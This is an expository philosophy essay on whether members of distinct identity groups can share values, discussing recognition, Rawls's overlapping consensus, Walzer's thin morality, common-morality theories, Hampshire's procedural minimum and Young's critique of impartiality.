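# Can almost everyone agree on some values in a society of distinct identity groups?

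## What it means to share values in a society of many identities

Many states contain people of different religions, ethnic origins, sexualities and political loyalties, and guarantee them the right to stay different. An identity group is a set of people who see themselves as belonging together in one of these ways, are seen that way by others, and consider their membership important. Recognition is public acceptance that a group's identity deserves respect. It often takes a legal form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) gives examples such as religious exemptions from general laws, ballots in several languages, ethnic quotas for seats in a legislature, religious courts with power over family law, and limited self-government for indigenous tribes.

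These guarantees of a group's right to remain distinct may also protect disagreement about values. On a common view, groups differ partly in their values, including their views on how people should worship, marry, bring up children or treat the old. If so, it is unclear what values a law protecting those differences leaves for everybody to share. Yet a society seems to need some shared values, if only to decide which differences to protect and which practices nobody should have to put up with.

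### Recognition and group rights

*The Politics of Recognition*, by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, is the best-known philosophical defence of the demand for recognition. Taylor argues that people work out who they are in dialogue with parents, partners, friends and sometimes opponents, and that this dialogue continues in their heads after the others have gone. Their identities therefore depend on how others respond to them. If a society keeps portraying a group as contemptible, the group's members may come to believe it, which Taylor considers a real injury. He also thinks the problem is modern. When social rank fixed people's identities, nobody had to ask for recognition, because everyone took the ranks for granted. Once people believe that each person, and each people, has an original way of being human, they can seek recognition and fail to get it.

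Much of the essay is about the tension between two kinds of politics that both appeal to equal respect. A politics of equal dignity gives every citizen the same rights and ignores the differences between them. A politics of difference asks the state to acknowledge what is distinctive about a group, and sometimes to treat groups unequally so that those distinctive features survive. Defenders of equal dignity call this discrimination. Their opponents answer that uniform treatment forces everyone into one mould, usually the majority's.

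Taylor's main case is Quebec. The province's laws barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any other language. Legislators wanted to ensure that future generations would speak French, not just that French would remain available to those who wanted it. Many other Canadians thought the laws conflicted with the individual rights and the protection against discrimination in the country's 1982 Charter of Rights. Taylor sides with Quebec, on the grounds that a liberal society may pursue such a collective goal as long as it respects those who do not share it and never infringes fundamental liberties. These include free speech, due process and the free practice of religion but not, in his view, the choice of language on a commercial sign.

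Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, reaches group rights from a more individualist starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a culture matters because it gives its members a secure sense of belonging and the options among which they choose (a "context of choice"). Members of the majority get both without effort, because even a state without an established church must run its schools and offices in some language and set its public holidays by some group's calendar. Members of minorities therefore face a disadvantage they did not choose, and fairness requires the majority to share the burden of correcting it. For Kymlicka, the strength of the claim depends on how the group became a minority. States incorporated indigenous peoples and national minorities by force, so these groups have a claim to govern themselves. Immigrants chose to move,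 so they have a claim to fairer terms of integration, such as exemptions from general rules.

Taylor finds this too weak. He says it may protect living people who would be lost without their culture, but it cannot justify measures to keep the culture going through indefinite future generations, which is what French Canadians and indigenous bands want.

The two theories also differ in how many values they expect everyone to share. Kymlicka derives group rights from autonomy and equality, so he needs citizens to accept at least those two values. Taylor doubts that liberal values are neutral between cultures. He calls liberalism "a fighting creed", the political expression of some cultures and incompatible with others. His example is the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, in which a liberal state could not compromise on incitement to murder. On this view, a society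 may have to insist on values that some of its citizens reject, and it should not pretend that everyone shares them.

### People who belong to several groups

Identity groups often differ in their values much less than the word "culture" suggests. Lawrence Blum (2010), in *Multiculturalism and Moral Education*, argues that experience, social position and history define racial groups more than values do, and that a label such as "Asian American" covers people with hardly any common culture. He cites survey researchers who found that black and white Americans differ little in fundamental values and disagree mainly about how much discrimination there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* reports a similar argument by Margaret Moore that the values of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland overlapped considerably, and that rival identities explain the conflict better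 than rival values do.

Members of the same group also differ in what they value. Philosophers call the assumption that they all share the same values essentialism. Alan Patten avoids it by saying that a culture is united by a common upbringing, through the same schools, media, language and stories, which can still leave people with different beliefs. Those who control a group's institutions may also not speak for all its members, and may enforce norms that others would reject if they could. The Pueblo, a Native American people, have had a membership rule that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. One would want to know what the women thought of that rule before calling it an expression of the group's values.

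In a British Academy lecture of 2000, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that nobody belongs to only one group. He imagined a woman of Ibo origin and Nigerian nationality who also holds British citizenship and lives in the United States. She is a Christian and a philosopher, paints, eats no meat, and firmly believes that aliens travel in UFOs, and each of these facts places her in a different group. Two citizenships compete in a way that a citizenship and a profession do not, though even a religion and a profession can compete for priority when a person has to act. Sen used this point against the politician Norman Tebbit's "cricket test", on which immigrants count as English only if they support England at cricket. He replied that the team someone cheers for is a separate matter from what citizenship demands. In his later book *Identity and Violence*, in a passage that Bouvot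 and Segalerba quote, he rests his hope for harmony on identities that "cut across each other", so that society does not split along one hardened line.

That hope may be sound about peace, but it does not produce a value that everyone shares. Ann and Bashir may share a religion, Bashir and Chloe a profession, and Chloe and Ann a neighbourhood, without all three having anything in common. Critics have also challenged the idea of identity itself. *Identity and Violence*, Prospect's review of Sen's book of that title, agrees with much of the book but complains that Sen never defines an identity, so the word can mean nearly anything. In *Duties of social identity?*, Madva, Gasdaglis and Doberneck raise intersectional objections to his picture of discrete groups. Intersectionality is the idea that memberships combine, so that being a black woman, for example, is more than the sum of being black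 and being a woman.

### Thin values, thick values and four levels of agreement

Part of the puzzle is that "sharing a value" can mean several different things. *Thick and Thin*, by the political theorist Michael Walzer (1994), begins with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little of the marchers' culture, but he understood the signs at once and felt that he could have carried one. The marchers wanted an end to their leaders' lies, to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of the party elite. They were not defending a philosophical theory of truth or justice, and if asked to describe a just society in full, they would have disagreed among themselves.

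In Walzer's terms, the marchers shared a thin meaning of "justice", which almost anyone can recognise from outside, while each also had a thick one, tied to a history and a way of life. A thin consensus is agreement on a few general values without agreement on the fuller way of life or belief around them. Walzer says morality is thick from the beginning, rather than a thin core to which people add local detail, and the thin part becomes visible only on special occasions, typically when people confront oppression. He expects that a written version of the thin part would consist mostly of prohibitions, against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny, and that the writer's own thick morality would colour the wording. These demands would still matter, and people are most passionate about them when somebody denies them.

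We can distinguish four levels of agreement. For example, a strict religious community and its secular neighbours might both value "a good upbringing".

Two groups agree on a value in name if both endorse the same phrase. For example, nearly everyone in either group will say that children deserve a good upbringing.

Two groups that share a value also agree in ranking if they give it the same priority. Suppose a father is considering a much better job in a distant city, and everyone agrees that his children will suffer from the move. If his community expects him to refuse the job and his neighbours expect him to take it, both groups value the children's welfare, but his community gives it higher priority.

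People agree in application if they judge cases alike. When parents take a fifteen-year-old out of school to learn the family trade, their community may see a model upbringing while their neighbours see neglect. The two groups may disagree about this case even if both value a good upbringing above everything else.

Two groups agree in reasons if they justify their judgements in the same way. The community and the neighbours would both condemn a father who locked his child in a cellar, but for different reasons. The community would say that God entrusted the child to him, and the neighbours would say that the child has a life of her own to lead.

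Groups can agree at one of these levels without agreeing at another. In the cellar case, they agree on the application but not on the reasons, and the philosopher John Rawls built his idea of an overlapping consensus on that pattern. Groups may also share a reason but disagree about how it applies, as when both appeal to the welfare of the child but disagree about the fifteen-year-old.

Agreement in name can conceal a great deal of disagreement. Taylor observes that everyone now accepts equal citizenship, and that people defend even the most reactionary positions in its terms. Opponents of votes for black citizens in the American South, for example, used "tests" for would-be voters as a pretext consistent with the principle. In the Quebec dispute, both sides believed in a list of individual rights, but they disagreed about how to weigh the survival of a culture against uniform treatment,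 and about whether the right to free expression covers shop signs. Still, they were closer than the quarrel made it seem. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs in other languages, but the judges thought it would have been reasonable to require French on every sign, with or without another language beside it.

People who endorse the same value sometimes share only a word, but a thin value in Walzer's sense seems to bring agreement on a range of clear cases, most of them flagrant abuses. The word "justice" on the Prague signs referred to definite wrongs, and onlookers who had never met the marchers could have named several of them. This agreement doesn't extend to how values should be ranked or how hard cases should be decided. The town's thin consensus about upbringing can be genuine, and enough for people to rescue the child from the cellar, without helping them set the school-leaving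 age.

### What "almost all" can mean

The claim that almost everyone holds a value is ambiguous too, and here some arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose that nine-tenths of a population belong to a majority group and one-tenth to a minority, and that 95% of the majority and 20% of the minority endorse some value. Total support is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 85.5% + 2% = 87.5%.

A newspaper could accurately report that nearly nine in ten citizens hold the value, although four in five members of the minority do not. Group-wise agreement, which is a value's support in the group that supports it least, is only 20%. If no one in the minority held the value, total support would fall by only two points, to 85.5%. A group that makes up a fraction *s* of the population can unanimously reject a value that has total support as high as 1 − *s*. Population averages therefore barely reflect the views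 of small groups, which most need recognition.

Group-wise agreement is difficult to measure because someone has to decide which groups to count. Suppose the minority has equal numbers of men and women, and its 20% agreement is the average of 35% among the men and 5% among the women. If the women count as a separate group, as the Pueblo example suggests they sometimes should, group-wise agreement drops from 20% to 5%. If the dividing continues until every dissenter is a group of one, the measure requires unanimity. Sen's list of overlapping memberships makes this a practical problem, since there is no neutral place to stop dividing and citizens may well disagree about which memberships matter.

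The share of people who endorse a whole list of values can be much smaller than the share who endorse each one. Suppose that ten values each have 95% support. If the same 5% of people dissent each time, then 95% of the population endorses all ten. If no one dissents from more than one value, the dissenters add up to 50% of the population, and only the other half endorses the whole list. If the answers are statistically independent, so that rejecting one value makes a person neither more nor less likely to reject another, the share is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty such values, the share is about 36% if the answers are independent, and it could be as low as zero if they are not.

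Agreement can be high when counted by person and low when counted by group, or the reverse. If the same 5% of people reject all ten values and form one identity group, 95% of people accept every value, but no value has the support of every group. If a different 5% reject each value and are spread evenly across groups, every value has 95% support in every group, but half the population rejects at least one. Scattered dissent is the bigger obstacle to a creed that each citizen must accept whole, but it is much better if the aim is that no group should live under values it rejects.

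### Agreement, possible agreement and correctness

High survey numbers would show that people agree at whichever level the question tested, but not whether those who now disagree could come to agree after reflection or discussion, or whether agreement would make a value right. Different kinds of evidence bear on each question.

Surveys and comparisons of cultures are the most direct evidence of whether people do agree on values. Declarations and court rulings are less direct evidence because they record what governments and judges accepted.

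Experiments can partly answer whether people could agree, by bringing together people with opposed identities and seeing whether their views change, but the question also depends on argument. Taylor gives some ground for hope. He says that a person who seriously studies a distant culture acquires new standards of judgement (a "fusion of horizons", in the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's phrase), so her present opinions are a poor guide to her later ones. Bekkers, in a thesis on moral conflicts over identity, is more doubtful. Keeping identities private fails for people who need to express theirs in public. Rational dialogue succeeds only if the parties already put universal moral norms above their own particular values. Empathy may leave two sides understanding each other deeply but no less opposed, or it may change how they see themselves without any criterion to show that the change was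 an improvement. However, Bekkers is asking for solutions that are both stable and just, and people in an experiment might reach agreement without meeting that standard.

No survey or experiment can show that agreement makes a value right. Taylor makes a related argument about the demand that people judge all cultures to be of equal worth. He argues that people can be asked to presume that an unfamiliar culture has something to offer, but cannot be required to reach a favourable verdict, any more than they can be required to find that the earth is round. Much the same reasoning applies to judging values by how many people hold them. If value judgements can be true or false, a nearly unanimous population can be mistaken. The free citizens of ancient Athens mostly took slavery for granted, though a count by group that included the slaves might have come out differently. If value judgements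 only express what people like, consensus shows what people like but cannot be correct about anything further. Some philosophers do hold that agreement makes principles right, but they usually mean the agreement that informed people would reach under fair conditions, which polls of actual opinion do not measure.

Agreement can matter whether or not consensus is a guide to the truth, because people who have to live under common rules have some claim to rules they can accept, even if better rules exist.

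## Philosophical arguments for a thin consensus

Several philosophers think that people with opposed ways of life can share some values, though none of them claims that people agree on very much. John Rawls looked for shared values in the principles of a constitution, Michael Walzer in the wrongs that strangers recognise, Bernard Gert and others in a short list of moral rules, and Stuart Hampshire in the practice of hearing both sides of a quarrel.

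### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asks what could hold a democracy together across generations when its citizens disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He thinks this disagreement is permanent, because only a state that suppressed the alternatives could keep everyone loyal to a single comprehensive doctrine, his term for a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers most of life.

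In later work, Rawls explained why free people go on disagreeing by listing the "burdens of judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, these include complex and conflicting evidence, vague concepts, considerations on both sides of a question, and the influence of a person's whole experience on how she weighs them. Two honest and intelligent people can therefore reach different religious beliefs. He calls this kind of disagreement reasonable pluralism.

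Gerald Gaus, a critic of Rawls from within the same liberal tradition, sets out the argument step by step in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*. Somewhat shortened, it runs:

1. A state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials one can reasonably expect all free and equal citizens to endorse.
2. In a free society, reasonable citizens hold many comprehensive doctrines that contradict one another.
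3. One cannot reasonably expect a citizen to endorse a doctrine that contradicts her own reasonable doctrine.
4. So a constitution whose justification depends on any one of these doctrines is illegitimate.
5. There is a political conception of justice that contradicts no reasonable comprehensive doctrine.
6. So a constitution that rests on this conception can be legitimate.

The political conception in step 5 is a set of principles only for a society's main institutions. Rawls builds it from ideas he finds already present in democratic public life, chiefly that citizens are free and equal and that society is a fair system of cooperation. He doesn't derive it from Kant's ideal of autonomy or Mill's ideal of individuality, because many citizens live by neither. He calls it a "module", meaning that citizens can fit it into different doctrines.

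Rawls's model case has three citizens. The first supports basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration. The second derives the same liberties from a general liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no all-encompassing doctrine, but thinks that political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls calls their agreement an overlapping consensus because each endorses the same political principles for their own moral reasons. He compares the principles to theorems that follow from different premises.

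The three citizens' agreement would survive a shift in power that would end a modus vivendi, a settlement that each side keeps only because it suits its present interests. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two hostile states, which either will break once it would gain by doing so. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended when one side became strong enough. But if the believers in the three citizens' society grew from a third of the population to nine-tenths, their faith would still teach toleration, and they would have the same reason as before to respect everyone else's liberties.

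This argument works only if the doctrines stay the same while power shifts, as Rawls acknowledges. A group close to power may well reinterpret its scriptures as permitting more than it used to think. But doctrines can also change in the direction Rawls hoped for. The Catholic Church had long held that a Catholic state should favour the true religion, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that human dignity gives everyone a right to religious freedom. While power remains balanced, it is hard to tell a consensus from a truce, because people who tolerate their neighbours on principle would give a pollster the same answer as people who are waiting for power to shift in their favour.

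### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls's argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which he defines partly in moral terms. Reasonable citizens are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do. They also accept the burdens of judgment and the limits these burdens place on the use of political power. Rawls (1997) writes in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

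Critics object that the consensus then follows from the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If the theorist counts nearly everybody, some will reject even rules against racial discrimination, and hardly any principle will be acceptable to all. If the theorist counts only people who already hold liberal values, agreement is easy, but it is unclear in what sense the principles are justified to the people left out. Joseph Raz suspected there may be no stable position between requiring actual agreement and requiring only that the principles be correct.

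The equality of men and women is an example. Many of the largest religions assign unequal roles to the sexes, and the philosopher Susan Okin worried that principles acceptable to followers of these religions would be too weak to secure women's equality. Calling those followers unreasonable would exclude a large part of the population from the consensus in some countries.

Jonathan Quong, one of Rawls's leading defenders, accepts that the theory covers only reasonable people. In an interview with Richard Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that the project is to work out how people who already accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation should argue with each other, given that they'll disagree about much else. It was never meant, he says, to justify liberalism to everyone. Unreasonable citizens have no say in what counts as justified, but they keep the same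 entitlements as other citizens. In Quong's view, these don't include a protected right to act against the equal standing of others, for example by marching as neo-Nazis.

This position is consistent, and perhaps the best one open to a Rawlsian. It also means that we can't use the theory to find out whether almost everyone shares liberal values. That would require counting how many citizens in each group meet the definition.

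### Disagreement about justice

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), and Gaus object that even reasonable people disagree about justice, because the burdens of judgment affect thinking about justice as much as thinking about God. Quong (2005), in *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*, calls this the asymmetry objection: if reasonable people disagree about both justice and the good life, why may the state act on a disputed view of justice but not on one of the good life?

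Gaus argues that step 3 must apply to any reasonable belief, since few people have a worked-out doctrine of everything. He imagines a citizen, Alpha, who thinks that a just constitution must protect private property. The majority prefers Rawls's own theory of justice and adopts a constitution that allows socialism. Alpha's view is reasonable and popular, so nobody can reasonably expect him to endorse the majority's constitution. By step 1, that constitution is illegitimate, just as a Catholic one would be.

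Rawls could relax the test and ask only that citizens see the constitution as reasonable, even if they prefer another. But then a constitution based on Mill's philosophy would pass too. Gaus concludes that free reasoning leads people to agree only on the abstract idea of a liberal order.

He also doubts that political beliefs are the ones people share. He notes that most Americans, though not all, agree that God exists, that children should respect their parents, and that people who work hard deserve more than those who don't. Rawls seems to be one of the few who deny the last claim. The beliefs nearly everyone shares could therefore be quite different from the principles suited to a constitution.

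Rawls came to accept much of this. He describes a family of liberal conceptions that all give basic liberties special priority over the general good, but that interpret the political values differently and may rank them differently. For example, citizens may want opposite abortion laws even if they accept all three of the political values that Rawls says are at stake: respect for human life, the reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women (quoted in Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014, *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*).

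In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel argues that political values alone cannot settle cases such as abortion. If the Catholic Church is right about the moral status of the foetus, he argues, it is unclear why toleration and women's equality should take priority. Anyone who sets the Church's teaching aside has therefore, in his view, already judged it false to some extent.

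Quong answers the asymmetry objection by arguing that the two disagreements differ in kind. He calls a disagreement justificatory when the parties share a standard for judging each other's arguments, and foundational when they don't. Fowler and Stemplowska relay his examples. Tony and Sara disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony appeals to religious freedom and Sara to equality of opportunity, but each regards the other's value as a real one. Mike and Sara disagree about recreational drugs. They share no standard, because Mike appeals to the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only what we owe to other people. Quong holds that reasonable disagreement about justice is always justificatory, because reasonable people by definition share the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. If Sara loses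 the vote to Tony, the winning policy still rests on a value she holds, which isn't the case if she loses to Mike.

Fowler and Stemplowska reply that it matters how much the parties must share. Suppose Alice thinks privacy at work is an important value and Rob thinks it isn't a value at all. If a disagreement is justificatory only when each side accepts every value the other brings up, theirs isn't, and many real disputes about justice probably aren't either. If it is enough to share basic commitments to freedom, equality and fairness, Rob may have to live under a policy based on a value he rejects. Citizens who share those commitments could then just as well vote on questions about the good life. Sara may also object more strongly to how Tony weighs two values they share than to a religious value she doesn't hold.

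*A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection to Political Liberalism* extends the objection by arguing that people can reasonably reject reciprocity itself, the commitment underlying Rawls's principle of legitimacy.

Quong's distinction is still useful, because people who lose to an argument they understand have been treated differently from people who lose to a revelation. But it explains why the losers might tolerate the result, and doesn't reduce the disagreement. In Rawls's consensus, citizens agree in name on a set of political values and agree that basic liberties take priority. They can otherwise disagree about how to rank those values, and often about how to apply them. Rawls wrote that agreement on principles would be "worthless" without agreed rules for applying them, but the rules he proposed specify what evidence to use (common sense and uncontroversial science),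 and people can follow them and still disagree about abortion.

### Shared reasons and converging reasons

Rawls's followers also disagree about whether citizens must accept a law for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states their common principle in a form that leaves this open:

A public has a justification for a coercive law exactly when each member has a good enough reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ.

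On a consensus view, *R*ᵢ must be a reason that everyone can share. Less strict versions let citizens rely on different reasons, as long as everyone recognises each reason as valid. Albert may then support a law for the sake of equal opportunity and Betty for the sake of religious freedom, provided that each cares about both. On a convergence view, which Gaus came to hold, Albert's reason may come from his religion and Betty's from hers, and neither has to find the other's reason persuasive. Similarly, two people can trade apples for bananas, each for their own reason.

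Convergence seems the better fit for a society of distinct identity groups, because it doesn't require the devout to translate their convictions into shared terms before those convictions can count. But if a private religious reason can help to justify a law, it can also count against one, so the more kinds of reasons theorists admit, the more grounds each citizen has for a veto. Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, argues that once people also disagree about what has been publicly justified, convergence liberals cannot stay true to their own motives without risking anarchism, since few if any laws would survive. The consensus view restricts the reasons for a veto just as it restricts the reasons for support, so religious critics regard it as biased against them.

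Rawls seems to have wanted citizens first to work out the political conception from shared ideas, and then each to find further support for it in their own doctrine.

### Taylor's unforced consensus

Charles Taylor applied the idea of converging reasons to the whole world in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He hoped that peoples with incompatible beliefs about God and human nature could agree on norms of conduct while each justified them in its own way, much as the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had tried to do.

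He separates the norms from the legal forms that protect them. Western law typically treats a right as something a person owns and can choose to invoke or waive. A society might reject this view as too individualistic and still agree that nobody may be tortured or killed at a ruler's whim.

Taylor's main example is Thailand, where reforming Buddhists came to support democracy and human rights. They drew on the Buddhist commitment to non-violence and the belief that each person is responsible for their own enlightenment, and owed little to Western ideas about the dignity of the autonomous individual. The example shows that people can reach the same norms from different starting points, but not that this is common, because the reformers were a minority among Thai Buddhists. Taylor expected agreement to be harder where a norm conflicts with people's sense of who they are, as equality between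 the sexes does for people attached to traditional roles.

Taylor promises that people can agree in name on norms, and agree on at least their most obvious applications. He deliberately leaves their reasons open, but he doesn't think they should stay open permanently. People who cannot see why their neighbours accept a norm may doubt that the neighbours mean it, and will not know how they will apply it to a new case. He therefore regards this agreement as a beginning, after which each side would have to learn something of how the other thinks.

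### Walzer's minimal morality

Rawls and Taylor think that people with different doctrines can construct an agreement. Michael Walzer thinks that a thin agreement already exists, though people seldom notice it. He argues in *Thick and Thin* from three premises: that morality is thick from the beginning, that full moralities contain some similar prohibitions, and that in a crisis people can recognise these prohibitions in one another's demands, as Walzer did with the marchers in Prague. The minimum is an abstraction from the full moralities.

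The evidence for the last premise is somewhat selective. The protests that move people abroad are those whose demands they already share. In 2018, crowds in Pakistan blocked roads after the Supreme Court acquitted Asia Bibi, a Christian woman sentenced to death for blasphemy, and many of the protesters wanted her hanged. They too believed they were defending justice, but most foreign viewers would not have wanted to join them. Together, these protests and the Prague march suggest that a protest sometimes reveals a shared minimum and sometimes a clash of full moralities.

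Walzer could answer that the minimum covers only flagrant wrongs, and that a foreigner can easily recognise what Bibi suffered as one. He may be right, but the protesters would have called it the punishment of a crime. They presumably condemned murder as firmly as anyone, but did not think killing her would be murder.

Walzer doesn't expect the Czechs to want the same health service he would, and thinks they should choose one that suits their own history. His argument for a moral minimum supports agreement on values in name and on flagrant abuses, but leaves the ranking of values, the reasons for them and most ordinary policy to each people's own thick morality. It also doesn't show that every morality contains the minimum, which is a factual claim that a few vivid examples of marches can't establish.

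### Common morality

Other philosophers, several of them writing about medical ethics, have tried to write down the part of morality that people share. Bernard Gert, in *Common Morality* (2004), lists ten rules. Five forbid causing harms that every rational person wants to avoid: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom, and loss of pleasure. The other five are not to deceive, to keep promises, not to cheat, to obey the law, and to do one's duty. All ten have exceptions. To decide whether a violation is justified, Gert asks what would happen if everyone knew they were allowed to break the rule in similar circumstances, and whether an impartial rational person could accept the result.

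Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first published in 1979), work with four principles: respect for autonomy, doing no harm, doing good, and justice. One of them favoured a form of utilitarianism, on which the right rules are those with the best consequences, and the other thought some duties don't depend on consequences. They found that this disagreement about moral theory made little difference to the principles. Sissela Bok, in *Common Values* (1995), seeks agreement on even less: duties of mutual care and reciprocity, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and some basic fairness in settling disputes.

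The accounts differ in detail, but one can put the argument for a common morality roughly like this:

1. No group can last for long unless its members care for one another to some degree and limit violence, deceit and betrayal.
2. So every lasting society has rules on these matters.
3. Everyone who is serious about morality accepts such rules, whatever else they believe.
4. So there is a common morality, and people can use it to criticise the customs of any particular group.

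Premise 1 is plausible but too weak to support the conclusion. Many societies have survived while their members refrained from killing one another but raided and enslaved their neighbours. Bok recognises that communities have often applied the basic rules only to insiders. The phrase "Do not kill" may therefore be found everywhere, but the people it protects differ from place to place. This gap is serious for a society of several identity groups, where the question is often whether the rule covers the other groups.

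Premise 3 has drawn the most criticism. Beauchamp and Childress describe the common morality as the norms that "all morally serious persons" share. If someone denies one of the norms, a defender can say that person isn't morally serious. The claim would then be true by definition, so no evidence could count against it and it would tell us nothing about actual people.

Beauchamp answered in *A Defense of the Common Morality* (2003) that the claim can be tested empirically. Researchers would first screen people for a commitment to morality, without using the norms they wanted to test as criteria. They would then check whether the people who passed accept those norms, whatever their culture. For instance, researchers could select people who accept some duty not to harm others, then ask them about keeping promises, telling the truth and punishing the innocent.

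This answers the charge of circularity, since such a study could fail. But even a successful study might not show that almost everyone agrees. Suppose that 70% of people pass the screen and all of them accept every norm. That would confirm Beauchamp's claim about the morally committed, but it wouldn't show whether the other 30%, who might be concentrated in particular groups, accept the norms. Beauchamp could reply that amoral people don't affect what morality requires, and he may be right, but their number still matters to the people who have to live with them.

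The common-morality theorists expect people to agree in name on more values than Walzer does, and to judge clear cases alike. They acknowledge that some disagreement remains. Gert says that well-informed, impartial people may rank harms differently, and may disagree about whether the rules protect foetuses or animals. Beauchamp and Childress hold that any of their four principles can give way to another, and they do not rank the principles in a fixed order.

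In at least one case, people agreed on specific judgments more easily than on principles. In the 1970s, a US commission of eleven members with varied religious and professional backgrounds drew up ethical guidance for medical research. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with it, reported in *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981) that the members largely agreed about particular kinds of research but began to differ when they explained why. Eleven people who chose to serve on a government commission don't represent a divided society, but their experience suggests that a list of general values isn't always the best place to look for agreement.

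### Hampshire's procedural minimum

Stuart Hampshire gave up the search for a shared list. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999) he argues that people will always disagree about the good, that each person is also divided within himself or herself, and that it would be a mistake to hope for harmony in either case. What people can share is a way of dealing with conflict, which he sums up in the old legal maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". His argument runs:

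1. Conflicts between conceptions of the good will not end.
2. People who don't want force to decide these conflicts need some procedure for deciding them.
3. A procedure is fair only if it hears the opposing sides.
4. Everyone already knows what it is to weigh opposing considerations, because everyone does this when making a difficult choice.
5. So everyone can recognise the hearing of both sides as a norm of fairness, whatever else they value.

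Hampshire points out that societies with quite different moralities have courts, councils and assemblies where rival parties argue their case. These institutions vary with local history, and people may think a particular court is corrupt, but they can think so only because they have some idea of what a fair hearing would be.

This minimum is probably not purely procedural. Someone who believes that God has revealed the truth may see no point in hearing the heretic, and someone who expects to win by force has little reason to negotiate, so premise 4 doesn't apply to them. A judge can weigh the case for and against burning a heretic without letting the heretic speak. To think the heretic deserves a hearing, he must already give some weight to the heretic's standing, or at least to peace, and these are substantive values. Joshua Cohen argued similarly in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994)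 that people who disagree about substance can be expected to disagree about procedure too, because they judge procedures by their substantive values. Walzer objected similarly to Jürgen Habermas, who derives norms from the conditions of free and equal discussion. In Walzer's view, people willing to follow Habermas's rules already have most of a democratic culture.

Hampshire's norm requires less than Habermas's, which makes it easier to accept but also weaker. A court that heard two men dispute the ownership of a slave would have heard both sides without hearing the slave. The maxim doesn't settle who counts as a side, which is often the main point in dispute for identity groups. When the Pueblo defended their membership rule, the women whose children it excluded might have asked to be heard as a separate side.

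Hampshire knew that not everybody accepts even this much. He had interrogated Nazi leaders as a British intelligence officer, and regarded Nazism as an attempt to abolish the whole idea of fairness. So hearing both sides is a value, though a very thin one, and some people reject it. We can expect agreement in name on this one norm and on its plainest applications, such as that a court should not condemn someone without letting him answer the charge. People who disagree about everything else can still use it to reach a decision. In a hard case, they can't do that with Walzer's minimum or a list of common rules. Whether the losers then accept the decision will depend partly on how much they have lost.

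## Philosophical arguments against seeking consensus

Rawls, Walzer, Gert and Hampshire disagree about what people share, but they all think it is worth looking for. Other philosophers think the search is a mistake. Some suspect that the supposed common ground is really the outlook of the strongest group. Others think people can live together without common ground. Still others think thin values mean too little to guide anyone, or are too weak to hold a society together.

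### Young on impartiality and power

In *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference*, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1990) discusses Richard Wasserstrom's ideal of a just society, in which a person's race or sex would matter no more than eye colour does now. Everyone would live under the same rules, and any law that distinguished between groups would be suspect. Young respects this ideal and grants that it helped excluded groups win equal rights, but she objects to what happens when people apply it while some groups still have more power than others.

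The newcomers must then follow rules that others have already set. Members of the powerful group don't notice that these standards came from them. They think of their own accent and family life as normal, and believe that only other people have a "culture". Anyone who doesn't fit must either imitate them or count as deviant, and may come to feel ashamed of her accent or her parents. In 1986, for example, Californian voters declared English the state's official language. Only people who don't already speak the common language have to learn it, though the requirement looks neutral because anyone can learn a language.

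Something similar can happen in a discussion that is open to everyone. Young cites Jane Mansbridge's study of a New England town meeting. Women, black people and the poor took less part than white middle-class men, who had more practice at speaking persuasively, and mothers and old people found it harder to get to the meeting. A record of what the town agreed on might have reflected mostly what those men thought. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for shared values, because people who keep quiet are easily counted as agreeing.

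Young wants the public to help oppressed groups organise, to make officials show that they have considered these groups' views, and to give each group a veto over policies that affect it directly, such as land use policy for American Indian reservations or reproductive policy for women.

The second example is difficult because women disagree about abortion, so whoever casts the veto on their behalf will side with some women against others. Young would give representation only to social groups, whose members share a way of life, not to groups that share an ideology, such as feminists or opponents of abortion. She knows that social groups are divided, and wants a black caucus to give women a voice of their own and a women's caucus to do the same for black people. But this raises the old question of where to stop dividing. She also concedes that she can't say who should decide which groups qualify,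 since the body that decides would itself have to represent them. In her view, every political order has this problem, and no philosophical argument can solve it.

Young's criticism also depends on a value she expects her readers to share. She says the movements she defends certainly want to affirm that all persons have equal moral worth. Someone who thinks women should have less say in public affairs would see nothing wrong with Mansbridge's town meeting. Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, similarly argues that feminist and multicultural movements often seek special treatment as a means to equal citizenship, which is a liberal aim. Young gives good reason to think that a powerful group can mistake its own reading of equality for the only one. But her argument is about how to apply equality, and it would fail if people rejected equality itself.

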